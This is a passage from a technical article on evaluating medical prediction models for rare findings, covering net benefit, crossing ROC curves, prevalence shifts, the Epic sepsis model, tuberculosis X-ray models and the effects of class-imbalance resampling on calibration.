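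The Brier score instead gives a miss a penalty of 1 − c, so a miss becomes less serious as the threshold c rises. Flores and colleagues defend this for patients who agree on how bad the disease is but disagree on how bad the treatment is. If the disease has a harm of 1 and the treatment has a harm of c, treating a sick patient gains 1 − c and treating a healthy one loses c. This assumes the treatment is equally burdensome for the sick and the healthy. Millard and colleagues agree that misses often become less serious as the threshold rises, but doubt that the penalties for a miss and a false positive usually add up to a constant.

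The disagreement has little practical effect for rare findings with low thresholds. As the threshold rises from 1% to 10%, the penalty for a miss in the Brier average falls only from 0.99 to 0.90, so averaging loss and averaging net benefit will usually rank models in the same order.

### Limited capacity

Net benefit assumes that every flagged patient gets the follow-up. Suppose a hospital uses a 1% threshold but can offer only 300 CT scans for the 10,000 X-rays. If it sees only A's flags, it has to pick 300 of the 1,160 flagged patients at random, and about 47 of them will have the finding. A's net benefit then falls from 0.0170 to 0.0044. B flags only 218 patients, so all of them get a scan and its net benefit stays at 0.0119, which is now higher than A's.

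Singh, Shah and Vickers, in *Assessing the net benefit of machine learning models*, call the value under such a limit the realized net benefit. They calculate it for a hypothetical model used to select patients for intensive care when only a few beds are free. Converting surgical beds for patients at very high risk recovers some of the lost benefit, but false positives then carry a higher penalty because each conversion takes a bed from surgery. A hospital can do these calculations before adopting a model, and may find that more beds would help more than a better classifier.

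If the limit is fixed and the hospital will always use all of it, the exchange rate no longer affects the choice of model. With K places and P positives, a model that puts TP positives in those places produces K − TP false positives and P − TP misses. The total cost is

c(K − TP) + (1 − c)(P − TP) = cK + (1 − c)P − TP

Only the last term depends on the model, so the best model is the one that finds the most positives among its top K patients. For the 300 scans, the hospital should use the scores and scan all 218 patients in the highest group plus 82 from the middle group. That would find about 125 positives, for a net benefit of 0.0123 at the 1% threshold.

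## Why threshold-free and threshold-dependent measures disagree

AUROC and the Brier score often favour a different model from F1 or net benefit, for four main reasons. The models' scores may be on different scales, their ROC curves may cross, the measures may weight errors differently, or someone may have tuned one model's threshold on the test data. All four can occur with common findings, though rarity can make their effects larger.

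### The same ranking on a different scale

Suppose a software update doubles the odds corresponding to every risk that the three-score X-ray classifier outputs. The predicted risk for the middle group of 942 patients rises from 6.4% to 12%. The order of the patients doesn't change, so AUROC stays at 0.926 and average precision at 0.379. But at a threshold of 10%, the classifier now flags the middle group as well as the top one, which moves it from setting B to setting A. Sensitivity rises from 60% to 90%, F1 falls from 0.574 to 0.265, and net benefit falls from 0.0109 to 0.0071.

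For example, Van Calster and colleagues applied logistic recalibration to ADNEX, the ovarian tumour model. Of the 894 women, 49% had a malignant tumour, so the finding was not rare. The threshold for advanced surgery stayed at 10%.

| | Before recalibration | After recalibration |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.911 | 0.911 |
| Brier score | 0.133 | 0.118 |
| Sensitivity | 95.4% | 98.4% |
| Specificity | 64.3% | 41.5% |
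| F1 | 0.818 | 0.756 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.799 | 0.700 |
| Matthews coefficient | 0.625 | 0.480 |
| Net benefit | 0.443 | 0.444 |

Log loss, summed over all the women, also improved, from 370 to 337. (The preprint misprints the second figure as 377, but it reports a log-likelihood of −337.) The recalibrated model's observed-to-expected ratio and slope are both exactly 1, which suggests that the correction was fitted and tested on the same women. This should make the result look only very slightly better than it is, because the correction has just two adjustable numbers and the data include 434 malignant tumours.

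Recalibration roughly doubled the odds, so the old cutoff of 10% corresponds to a recalibrated risk of a little over 20%. Women with a recalibrated risk between 10% and that level now count as high risk. The sensitivities and specificities imply that 118 women crossed the threshold, 13 with a malignant tumour and 105 with a benign one. Sensitivity rose by only 3 percentage points, because the model had already found 414 of the 434 malignant tumours, while specificity fell by 23 points. Balanced accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity, so it fell by 10 points.

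Net benefit hardly changed because 13 of the 118 extra positives were true positives, which is 11%, just above the 10% threshold. At that threshold, each false positive counts as one-ninth of a true positive, so the 105 extra false positives offset 11.7 of the 13 extra true positives. The net gain is equivalent to 1.3 true positives among 894 women. That is too small to show that recalibration improved decisions at this threshold, but it does show that the drop in F1 is no reason to return to the original risks.

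In their simulation, the true risks and eight distorted versions of them all had an AUROC of 0.746, but net benefit at a 10% threshold ranged from 0.096 to 0.231. The version with the lowest net benefit pushed risks below 50% towards 0 and the others towards 1. It had the highest accuracy in the comparison (0.737), yet flagging everyone would have had more than twice its net benefit.

Another version instead raised predicted risks above 10% and lowered those below it. No patient's risk crossed the threshold, so F1 and net benefit were the same as for the true risks. The Brier score was 0.442, compared with 0.177 for the true risks and 0.21 for predicting the prevalence for every patient. Reporting only AUROC, F1 and net benefit would have missed this severe miscalibration.

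### Curves that cross

Another classifier, like the three-score one, is calibrated and sorts the 10,000 X-rays into three groups. It performs worse than the three-score classifier at the top of the ranking but better further down.

| | Three-score classifier | Rival |
|---|---|---|
| Positives found with 98 false positives | 120 | 80 |
| Positives found with 980 false positives | 180 | 192 |
| AUROC | 0.926 | 0.945 |
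| Average precision | 0.379 | 0.272 |
| Net benefit at 5% | 0.0128 | 0.0140 |
| Net benefit at 20% | 0.0096 | 0.0056 |

The rival has the larger AUROC, but a hospital with a threshold of 20% would do much better with the three-score classifier. The two ROC curves cross at a false-positive rate of 7.9%, with the three-score classifier more sensitive below that rate and the rival more sensitive above it. The range above 7.9% covers 92% of the horizontal axis and accounts for most of the area under both curves, but the hospital would never operate there.

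A hospital can find the threshold at which to switch classifiers by drawing a straight line that touches both curves from above. The crossing point doesn't give this threshold directly. The line runs from (0.01, 0.60) on the first curve to (0.10, 0.96) on the second, so its slope is 4. With 49 negatives for each positive, that slope means 49/4 = 12.25 additional false positives for each additional true positive, which corresponds to a threshold of 7.5%. The rival is better below this threshold, and the three-score classifier is better above it.

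If one model's curve lies above the other's everywhere, the model with the lower curve cannot perform better when each uses its best threshold for the costs in question. A disagreement between measures must then have another cause.

### Different costs for the same errors

A weaker classifier assigns a risk of 50% to 200 of the X-rays and a risk of about 1% to the other 9,800. Its risks are calibrated, and its ROC curve lies below the three-score classifier's throughout. Clinicians have set a threshold of 5% for both.

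| | Three-score classifier | Weaker classifier |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.926 | 0.745 |
| Brier score | 0.0130 | 0.0149 |
| True positives at 5% | 180 | 100 |
| False positives at 5% | 980 | 100 |
| F1 | 0.265 | 0.500 |
| Net benefit | 0.0128 | 0.0095 |

F1 is nearly twice as high for the weaker classifier, although nothing is wrong with the three-score classifier's ranking or predicted risks. The three-score classifier finds 80 more positives but produces 880 more false positives, or 11 for each extra true positive. The clinicians accept up to 19 false positives per true positive. Starting from an F1 of 0.5, however, an extra true positive raises F1 only if it brings fewer than 3 false positives. If each classifier instead used the cutoff that maximised its own F1, the three-score classifier would be ahead again, with an F1 of 0.574 against 0.500.

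The same arithmetic applies to ADNEX, where recalibration added 8.1 false positives for each extra true positive. Net benefit rose slightly because this ratio was below its break-even value of 9 at the chosen threshold. F1 and balanced accuracy fell because their break-even values were far lower, at 1.4 and 1.06. Rescaling the predicted risks changed the flags but not AUROC, and F1 and net benefit moved in opposite directions because they give false positives different weights.

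### A threshold tuned on the test data

Suppose two programs give identical scores to 500 X-rays, ten of them positive. The positives rank 1st, 2nd, 4th, 7th, 9th, 20th, 35th, 60th, 120th and 300th, so both programs have an AUROC of 0.897. The first program's team set its threshold on earlier data, and that threshold flags the top 20 X-rays, for an F1 of 0.40. The second program's team tries every threshold on the test set and keeps the one with the highest F1, which flags the top nine, for an F1 of 0.53. A paper comparing the programs would report equal AUROCs but a clearly higher F1 for the second, even though only the thresholds differ.

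Some of that gain may be real, if the earlier threshold was poorly chosen. Some of it is luck, which can raise F1 a lot when positives are few. For example, if a score is pure noise and the test set has 50 X-rays with one positive, the expected F1 is at most 0.039 when the number of flags is fixed in advance. Someone who sees the outcomes can instead put the cutoff at the positive. If the positive is at rank r, F1 is then 2/(1 + r), which averages 0.14 over the 50 possible ranks, more than three times as high.

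Tuning both thresholds on the test data makes the comparison fairer but leaves both figures too high. The comparison is least fair when only the new model's threshold is tuned and the older model stays at the default cutoff of 0.5, where it may flag nobody.

### The Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems offers hospitals a model that scores each inpatient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail, from 0 to 100 every few minutes. Epic reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83 for the first version. In 2021, Andrew Wong and others at the University of Michigan tested the model on about 38,000 hospital stays, 6.6% of them with sepsis, and found an AUROC of 0.63. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) lists a sensitivity of 33%, a specificity of 83% and a positive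 predictive value of 12% at the hospital's alert threshold, a score of 6.

The model raised an alert for nearly one patient in five. Even if doctors responded only to a patient's first alert, they would have to evaluate eight patients to find one with sepsis, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. If they re-evaluated the patient at every alert, looking for sepsis in the next four hours, the number would be 109, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic’s Sepsis Prediction Model*. The model missed 1,709 patients with sepsis, though 60% of them still received timely antibiotics.

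Epic's sepsis alert had a poor AUROC at Michigan, although many people remember it as a case of a good AUROC hiding a bad alert. The conflict was between that AUROC and Epic's own, and it arose because the two teams defined sepsis and dated its onset differently. Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to the moment when a clinician intervened.

In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) tested the first version on 77,582 stays at the same hospital. They took each patient's highest score up to a certain moment, varied that moment, and found that the timing made a large difference.

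| Scores included | AUROC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In the last row, the positive predictive value is about the same as the share of stays with sepsis (4.9%), so an alert carried no information. The model used antibiotic orders as an input, and much of its apparent skill came from detecting that doctors were already treating the patient. All three measures fall here because the change is in the data, whereas none of the four causes above would lower all three.

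Patel and colleagues pooled three studies of the first version and got an AUROC of 0.65. AUROCs at individual hospitals ranged from 0.54 to 0.72. In 2022, Epic released a second version, which is built from decision trees and which hospitals can tune on their own records. By August 2025, 95 organizations with 731 hospitals were using the second version, while more than 100 organizations still had the first.

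*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the second version of the model on 227,091 encounters at four health systems. The second version outperformed the first at every site and every threshold. To compare the sites, Wong, Currey and colleagues found the score threshold that gave 60% sensitivity at each.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
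|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score that gives 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| Positive predictive value | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Encounters with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |

The problem of scale affects the choice of cutoff. At Epic's suggested starting cutoff of 25, sensitivity would be below 60% at Michigan and above 60% at the other three. MetroHealth has a higher AUROC than Oregon but a lower positive predictive value, mostly because sepsis is much rarer at MetroHealth.

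The 60% sensitivity figure also omits patients who developed sepsis before a blood count was available. The researchers excluded them because the model gives no reliable score in the first hour until it has that count. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan, and counting them as missed lowers sensitivity there to about 42%.

The results also depend on whether you count patients or scores. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) ran the second version of a sepsis prediction model silently, without local tuning, on 31,951 stays at three hospitals near Boston. With one score per stay, AUROC was 0.86, with six false alerts for each true one. When they evaluated the scores hour by hour, asking whether sepsis followed within eight hours, AUROC was 0.62, with 24 false alerts for each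 true one. Silencing further alerts for eight hours after each alert, as many hospitals do, lowered AUROC to 0.53.

Tuttle and colleagues argue that the usual method overstates the model's performance, partly because patients without sepsis tend to leave early and so have little time to trigger a false alert. The median stay was 4.7 hours for patients without sepsis and 6.8 days for those with it. But the size of the drop in AUROC depends on the method and the site. Wong and colleagues also evaluated individual scores, over a four-hour horizon, and still found AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.86. The predictive value, which is more relevant to a nurse who has to answer each alert, fell much further, to between 2% and 4%.

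### Finding the cause

As the sepsis studies show, the first check is whether both measures were calculated on the same cases, with the same definition of a positive and the same unit of counting. If they were, there is a separate test for each of the four causes.

| Cause | What to plot or recompute | Result if this is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Different scales | Calibration plots, then the measures again with both models recalibrated or flagging equal numbers of patients | The disagreement shrinks or disappears |
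| Crossing curves | Both ROC curves on one plot, enlarged at low false-positive rates | A different model is ahead in the region used |
| Different costs | Extra false positives per extra true positive, from the two confusion matrices | The ratio lies between the rates that the two measures imply |
| A tuned threshold | F1 or net benefit with both thresholds fixed on other data | The tuned model loses its advantage |

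A pure change of scale shows up even faster in a plot of one model's scores against the other's, because all the points lie on a single rising curve. Comparing the versions at their own best cutoffs also works. Van Calster and colleagues did this for ADNEX, weighting a missed cancer nine times as heavily as a false positive. The lowest expected cost was 0.355 both before and after recalibration, at cutoffs of 6% and 15%. At the fixed cutoff of 10%, the expected costs work out to 0.385 and 0.371, a difference that comes only from where that cutoff falls on each version's scale.

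When a test set has few positives, ROC curves often cross by chance. With ten positives and a sensitivity of 60%, the standard error is about 15 percentage points, so a 20-point gap between two models may be due to chance. With 200 positives, the standard error is about 3.5 points. One can check how reliable a crossing is by resampling the patients many times and recording which model has the higher sensitivity at the relevant false-positive rate.

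Decision curves can cross even when ROC curves don't, so it is better to recalibrate both models before drawing the decision curves. After the software update that doubled the odds, the three-score classifier has a higher net benefit than the weaker classifier at a 5% threshold (0.0128 versus 0.0095) but a lower one at 10% (0.0071 versus 0.0089). Someone looking only at the decision curves might conclude that each model suits a different group of clinicians. After recalibration, the three-score classifier's net benefit at 10% returns to 0.0109, and it is ahead at both thresholds.

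## Resampled training data and test sets with a different prevalence

Developers often change the share of positives on purpose. A random sample of 500 X-rays would contain only about ten with the finding, so they build an enriched test set with many more. They may also balance the training data so that it has as many positives as negatives. In both cases, the finding is much rarer in the clinic where the classifier is used than it was in the data, and the same arithmetic applies.

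### What prevalence changes

The arithmetic assumes that the two populations differ only in their proportions of positives and negatives, and that the distribution of scores within each class is the same in both. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, note that this assumption is reasonable if researchers select cases only by whether they have the finding.

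Sensitivity, specificity and AUROC then stay the same, because sensitivity and specificity are each calculated within one group and AUROC compares pairs made up of one case from each group. Measures that pool the two groups change. The table shows setting A and the three-score classifier in two other populations, with the same scores and cutoffs.

| | 50% prevalence | 2% prevalence | 0.5% prevalence |
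|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity and specificity at A | 90%, 90% | 90%, 90% | 90%, 90% |
| Positive predictive value at A | 90% | 15.5% | 4.3% |
| F1 at A | 0.900 | 0.265 | 0.083 |
| Matthews coefficient at A | 0.80 | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| AUROC, three scores | 0.926 | 0.926 | 0.926 |
| Average precision, three scores | 0.910 | 0.379 | 0.152 |
| Brier score, three scores | 0.244 | 0.0130 | 0.0058 |
| Brier score of predicting the prevalence | 0.250 | 0.0196 | 0.0050 |
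| Observed-to-expected ratio | 2.8 | 1.0 | 0.33 |

An F1 of 0.90 in one paper and 0.083 in another could come from the same classifier. The Brier score is misleading in the other direction, because it looks best at 0.5% prevalence, where the classifier does worse than predicting the prevalence for everyone. Its predicted risks were calibrated for a prevalence of 2%, and at 0.5% they add up to three times the actual number of positives.

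### Restating results from an enriched test set

An enriched test set can still provide estimates of performance in the clinic. If the prevalence is q in the test set and p in the clinic, each positive gets a weight of p/q and each negative a weight of (1 − p)/(1 − q). Any measure can then be calculated from the weighted cases.

Suppose a test set has 500 positives and 500 negatives, and setting A flags 450 of the positives and 50 of the negatives. The positive predictive value is 90%. To match a clinic with a prevalence of 2%, each positive gets a weight of 0.04 and each negative a weight of 1.96. The flags then count as 18 true positives and 98 false positives, so the positive predictive value is 15.5%. The same weights work for F1, average precision and the Brier score. A reader who has only the sensitivity and specificity can calculate the predictive value at the clinic's prevalence with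 Bayes' rule.

Weighting can't make up for a shortage of negatives, because each false positive now counts 49 times as much as a true positive. Setting B would flag about five of the 500 negatives, which is consistent with an underlying false-positive rate of 0.3% to 2.3%. Its positive predictive value at 2% prevalence could therefore be anywhere from 35% to 79%.

Sometimes the reader has to work out the test set's prevalence from the reported metrics. *A Systematic Evaluation of Imbalance Handling Methods in Biomedical Binary Classification* (Chen, Su and colleagues, 2026) lists a test set of 2,000 bone X-rays, 17% of them abnormal. It reports a sensitivity of 64.4%, a specificity of 93.3% and an accuracy of 79.5% for one model. Accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity, weighted by the shares of positives and negatives, so these numbers imply that about 48% of the X-rays were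 abnormal. At 17% prevalence, the model's precision would be about 66% instead of the reported 90%, and its F1 would be 0.65 instead of 0.75.

### When the patients differ too

The weights are wrong if the clinic's patients differ from the test patients in more than prevalence. Setting A's false-positive rate of 10% might be an average of 5% among people with healthy lungs and 30% among people with some other lung disease, who make up a fifth of the negatives. In a chest clinic where they make up half of the negatives, the rate would be 17.5%. The positive predictive value would be 9.5% instead of 15.5%, at the same 2% prevalence. Sensitivity can also fall if the clinic sees earlier or milder disease than the test set contained.

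Prevalence alone doesn't change AUROC, so if AUROC differs between two hospitals by more than chance would explain, something else about the patients, images or labels must differ. Similar AUROCs don't rule out such differences, since their effects can cancel out.

### Tuberculosis models in four cohorts

Both kinds of change appear in *Beyond Benchmark Scores* (Akhtar, Tanveer and Arshad, 2026), an audit of four vision-language models on 12,200 chest X-rays from four datasets. Three of the models were trained on medical images and text, and the fourth, OpenCLIP, on general web images. Without further training for this task, each model scored an X-ray by comparing it with written descriptions of X-rays with and without tuberculosis. The table shows the two best models.

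| | Montgomery | Shenzhen | TBX11K | VinDr-CXR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share with tuberculosis | 42% | 51% | 11% | 5.5% |
| Other patients | Normal | Normal | Half healthy, half sick | Mostly no finding |
| AUROC, CheXficient | 0.969 | 0.950 | 0.795 | 0.878 |
| AUROC, MedSigLIP | 0.976 | 0.907 | 0.800 | 0.829 |
| AUPRC, CheXficient | 0.976 | 0.959 | 0.436 | 0.286 |
| AUPRC, MedSigLIP | 0.979 | 0.921 | 0.318 | 0.207 |
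| Brier score, CheXficient | 0.133 | 0.197 | 0.099 | 0.075 |
| Brier score, MedSigLIP | 0.101 | 0.157 | 0.171 | 0.146 |
| Brier score of predicting the prevalence | 0.244 | 0.250 | 0.099 | 0.052 |
| ECE, CheXficient | 0.183 | 0.247 | 0.089 | 0.106 |
| ECE, MedSigLIP | 0.181 | 0.148 | 0.257 | 0.282 |

(CheXficient's developers used VinDr-CXR in training, so its results in the last column may be too good.)

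AUPRC falls much further than AUROC, partly because of prevalence. CheXficient ranks patients better on VinDr-CXR than on TBX11K, but its AUPRC is lower on VinDr-CXR. Its AUPRC is 5.2 times the level expected by chance on VinDr-CXR and 3.9 times on TBX11K, where the chance level is each dataset's prevalence.

CheXficient also has its lowest Brier score on VinDr-CXR, although predicting a 5.5% risk for every patient would have done better. On TBX11K, it only matches predicting the same risk for every patient. Akhtar and colleagues warn that the model's output scores aren't calibrated probabilities, so poor Brier scores are to be expected.

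They also reweighted the Brier scores to fixed prevalences. On Montgomery, MedSigLIP has the better score at 50% prevalence (0.116 against 0.159), but CheXficient has the better score at 10% (0.032 against 0.039). The order reverses in the same way on Shenzhen and TBX11K. CheXficient assigns low probabilities to most patients, which produces small errors on negatives and large errors on positives. A developer who compared Brier scores on a balanced test set would therefore choose MedSigLIP, which has the worse score at 10% prevalence.

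In the most revealing comparison, Akhtar and colleagues kept the prevalence at 20%. They compared the 200 tuberculosis X-rays in TBX11K first with X-rays from 800 healthy people, then with X-rays from 800 people with other illnesses.

| AUROC | Against healthy people | Against sick people |
|---|---|---|
| CheXficient | 0.865 | 0.725 |
| MedSigLIP | 0.953 | 0.647 |
| BioMedCLIP | 0.872 | 0.611 |
| OpenCLIP | 0.602 | 0.527 |

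On VinDr-CXR, CheXficient's AUROC for tuberculosis was 0.945 against people with no finding but 0.466 against people with pneumonia, so it ranked pneumonia slightly above tuberculosis. Prevalence can't explain this difference. The models may be detecting abnormality in general, though the audit didn't establish why they fail. Also, some of the tuberculosis labels are radiologists' impressions that weren't confirmed by a laboratory test.

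Thresholds transferred badly too. Akhtar and colleagues set each model's threshold to reach 95% sensitivity on the TBX11K training images, then applied it to the four cohorts. Sensitivity stayed at 95% or more in only four of 16 cases, and two of those were OpenCLIP, which kept its sensitivity by flagging nearly everyone. The count makes the loss of sensitivity look worse than it was, because a threshold that only just reaches 95% would fall short about half the time even on new patients from the same population. Sensitivities ranged from 85% to 98%. Specificity was the bigger problem. With one unchanged threshold, CheXficient's specificity was 86% on Montgomery, 76% on Shenzhen, 35% on VinDr-CXR and 16% on TBX11K. It correctly left unflagged only one of the 210 VinDr-CXR patients with pneumonia.

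Training a model specifically for tuberculosis did not solve the problem. A conventional neural network trained on TBX11K reached an AUROC of 0.999 on that dataset's validation images but only 0.629 on both Shenzhen and Montgomery. Removing images that might be near-copies across datasets and retraining raised the AUROC to 0.733 on Shenzhen and 0.678 on Montgomery.

### How balancing the training data inflates risk

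Suppose 10,000 patients look identical to a model and have a true risk of 2%, so 200 have the finding and 9,800 don't. Random undersampling keeps all the positives and discards negatives until 200 of each remain. A model trained on these 400 patients will learn to predict a 50% risk, which matches the training data but is 25 times the true risk in the clinic. Random oversampling, which copies positives until there are 9,800 of each, has the same effect. So does class weighting if each error on a positive counts 49 times as much as an error on a negative.

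Balancing the training data multiplies each patient's predicted odds by the number of negatives per positive, here 49. The three-score classifier's risks of 55%, 6.4% and 0.23% would become 98%, 77% and 10%. A doctor who treats patients with a predicted risk above 5% would then treat all 10,000. At the default cutoff of 0.5, the balanced model flags the same patients as setting A, and so would a 2% threshold on the original risks.

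The correction divides out the training odds and multiplies by the clinic's:

corrected odds = model's odds × [p / (1 − p)] / [q / (1 − q)]

Here q is the share of positives in the training data and p is the prevalence in the clinic. Saerens and colleagues derive it from Bayes' rule and write it for a risk x as

corrected risk = (p/q)x / [(p/q)x + ((1 − p)/(1 − q))(1 − x)]

With x = 0.5, q = 0.5 and p = 0.02, this gives 2%. Piccininni, Wechsung and colleagues, in *Understanding random resampling techniques for class imbalance correction*, tested a correction for models trained on balanced data, using simulations and records from the International Stroke Trial. The correction generally improved calibration and left AUROC unchanged.

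The formula can also adjust a model's risks when it moves to a clinic with a different prevalence. At a prevalence of 0.5%, the three-score classifier's risks become 23%, 1.6% and 0.06%. This lowers the Brier score from 0.0058 to 0.0043, below the baseline of 0.0050. A hospital with a 5% threshold would no longer flag the middle group, whose risk is now 1.6%.

If nobody knows the clinic's prevalence, one can estimate it from the share of patients flagged:

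prevalence = (share flagged − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

Setting A flags 11.6% of patients, so the estimated prevalence is (0.116 − 0.10)/0.80 = 2%. When a finding is rare, a small error in the false-positive rate can change this estimate a lot. If the rate were really 11%, the same calculation would give 0.8%. Saerens and colleagues propose another method, which starts with a guessed prevalence and uses it to correct every risk. The average corrected risk becomes the next guess, and the process repeats until the guess stops changing. They trained a network on balanced artificial data and applied it where 10% of cases were positive. Their method estimated 14.7% on average, and the older one 18.1%. Even the better estimate would inflate the corrected odds by about half, so labelling a random sample of the clinic's own cases seems safer.

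### What the resampling studies found

van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022), in *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, tested undersampling, oversampling and SMOTE. The last of these creates artificial positives by interpolating between a real positive and its nearest neighbours. They used data on 3,369 premenopausal women with an ovarian tumour, 20% of them malignant, and fitted logistic regression models with three predictors. AUROC was 0.79 to 0.80 with every method. The models trained on the original data were well calibrated, while all the others greatly overestimated the risk of cancer. At thresholds of 30% and above, their net benefit was negative, so operating on nobody would have been better.

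Lowering the original models' cutoff from 0.5 to 0.19, the prevalence in the training data, had much the same effect on sensitivity and specificity as resampling. At a cutoff of 0.5, the original models had a sensitivity of about 30% and a specificity of 96%, while the models trained on resampled data had roughly 70% and 75%.

They then simulated 24 scenarios with 2,000 training sets each. Resampling did not raise the median AUROC in any scenario. Undersampling often lowered it, especially when there were few positives. With 2,500 patients and a 1% event rate, undersampling leaves only about 50 patients to train on.

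In *The harms of class imbalance corrections for machine learning based prediction models*, Carriero, Luijken and colleagues (2024) extended this to six types of model, including random forests and support vector machines. In their main simulation with a 2% event rate, logistic regression had a Brier score of 0.02 on the original data, 0.19 after undersampling, 0.16 after oversampling and 0.15 after SMOTE. Resampling improved AUROC for support vector machines and, to a lesser extent, random forests, but worsened it for XGBoost. They saw a similar pattern in the records of 34,098 intensive-care patients, 17% of whom died within 90 days, although resampling improved AUROC there only for support vector machines, and only slightly.

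Van Smeden and Van Calster worked on both of these studies, but a largely Danish group reached the same conclusion with real data. Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026), in *Tipping the Balance*, retrained 15 models on ten clinical datasets covering more than 600,000 patients. The median change in AUROC was −0.002 for oversampling, −0.004 for undersampling and −0.01 for SMOTE. Brier scores rose by a median of 0.029 to 0.080, depending on the method. (The text puts the median fall in AUPRC at 0.1 for oversampling and undersampling, but the individual results give about 0.01.)

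If balancing the training data multiplies the predicted odds by the number of negatives per positive, the calibration intercept should be minus the natural log of that number. This predictable shift accounts for most of the miscalibration that balancing causes.

| | Share with the outcome | Predicted intercept | Reported after resampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| van den Goorbergh and colleagues, simulations | 1% | −4.6 | −4.5 or lower |
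| Same, simulations | 10% | −2.2 | −2.1 or lower |
| Same, ovarian tumours | 19% | −1.4 | −1.3 to −1.5 |
| Andersen and colleagues, undiagnosed diabetes (XGBoost) | 4% | −3.2 | −1.8 to −3.4 |
| Same, coronary artery disease | 11% | −2.1 | −2.1 |
| Same, survival of sepsis | 93% | +2.5 | +2.5 |

In the sepsis data, the positives are the survivors, who are the majority, so balancing made the models underestimate the probability of survival. The value of −1.8 for diabetes comes from SMOTE, which adds artificial patients. These change the distribution of the positives as well as their number, so the formula doesn't fully apply.

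One of Andersen and colleagues' comparisons provides little evidence about resampling, because the "original" model for cardiovascular death appears to have already been balanced in some way. Its Brier score is 0.201, although only about 3% of patients had the outcome, and its intercept is −3.30.

### Whether recalibration repairs the damage

Adjusting only the model's intercept on the original training data corrects the average predicted risk. In simulations by van den Goorbergh and colleagues, this brought the median calibration intercept to between −0.07 and 0.03, except for standard logistic regression with 24 predictors and about 25 positives, where undersampling left too few patients to fit the model.

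SMOTE and, to a lesser extent, oversampling made the predicted risks too extreme, and adjusting the intercept can't correct that. Carriero and colleagues found that recalibration brought the Brier scores of all their models close together but left the calibration slopes unchanged. They conclude that recalibration often can't undo the harm. That is partly a result of their method, since Platt scaling would have adjusted the slope as well. But they also fitted the correction on the test data, which makes the corrected intercepts look better than they would in practice.

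Andersen and colleagues didn't test recalibration, but some of their results suggest that it couldn't correct all the harm from resampling. In the undiagnosed diabetes data, SMOTE lowered one model's AUROC from 0.84 to 0.73. Recalibration that keeps patients in the same order doesn't change AUROC, so it couldn't reverse that drop.

### The case for resampling

The studies above mostly used small sets of predictors, so their findings may not apply to neural networks that learn from images or text. These networks usually train on small batches. At 2% prevalence, about half of all batches of 32 X-rays contain no positives, and oversampling ensures that positives appear regularly during training.

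Chen and colleagues tested this idea on intensive-care records, sentences about drug side effects, and bone X-rays. They chose each model's cutoff on validation data, which avoids the unfair comparison at 0.5. Resampling and weighting lowered F1 for logistic regression. Oversampling raised the F1 of BERT, a language model, from 0.743 to 0.780, and weighting the classes raised the F1 of a random forest from 0.755 to 0.770. The gains on X-rays were tiny. Oversampling raised one network's F1 from 0.750 to 0.755, which is less than the standard deviation of about 0.01 between training runs. Undersampling and SMOTE generally made performance worse.

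AUPRC often fell even where F1 rose. With oversampling, for example, BERT's AUPRC fell from 0.800 to 0.783. Training the DINOv2 network to maximise F1 raised its F1 from 0.725 to 0.733 but lowered its AUPRC from 0.870 to 0.806. Chen and colleagues didn't measure calibration, and their rarest outcome affected 6.6% of patients. Their results support trying oversampling or weighting with large networks, but give little reason to expect much benefit on X-rays.

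*Implications of resampling data to address the class imbalance problem (IRCIP)* (Welvaars, Oosterhoff and colleagues, 2023) reports much larger gains in predicting unplanned readmission among 7,570 urology patients, 10% of whom were readmitted. Oversampling raised a random forest's AUROC from 0.82 to 0.96. But the paper describes five-fold cross-validation on each resampled dataset, so the test folds probably contained artificial patients built from patients in the training folds. The model would then have been tested on near-copies of its training cases. The logistic regression results also suggest that the test data were resampled. After undersampling, AUROC stayed at 0.77 while precision rose from 0.53 to 0.70, as one would expect if half of the test patients were now positive.

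The best example in favour of resampling comes from Andersen and colleagues, who used 3.7 million blood-glucose measurements from intensive care to predict low blood sugar, which occurred in 1.85% of cases. Undersampling raised a random forest's AUROC from 0.88 to 0.91, but AUPRC fell from 0.22 to 0.19 and the Brier score rose from 0.016 to 0.118. The original forest was badly overconfident, with a calibration slope of 0.11, so better tuning might have raised AUROC as much. However, undersampling left about 68,000 positives and as many negatives, under 4% of the data. With that many positives, a developer can discard negatives to save a lot of computing time, then use the correction formula to lower the predicted risks again.

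## Designing and reporting an evaluation

When a finding is rare, the number of positives limits how precisely a study can estimate sensitivity, however many X-rays the test set contains. If a classifier flags 18 of 20 positives, its sensitivity is 90%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 70% to 97%. At a prevalence of 2%, a study needs about 1,000 X-rays to include 20 positives. With the 200 positives in the running example, the interval for setting A's sensitivity is 85% to 93%. The interval for its specificity is narrower, 89.4% to 90.6%, because the example has 9,800 negatives.

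The uncertainty in AUROC also comes mostly from the positives. For the three-score classifier, the interval runs from 0.90 to 0.95, and chance variation among the 200 positives accounts for more than 99% of the variance. Doubling the number of negatives would hardly narrow the interval.

### How many positives are enough

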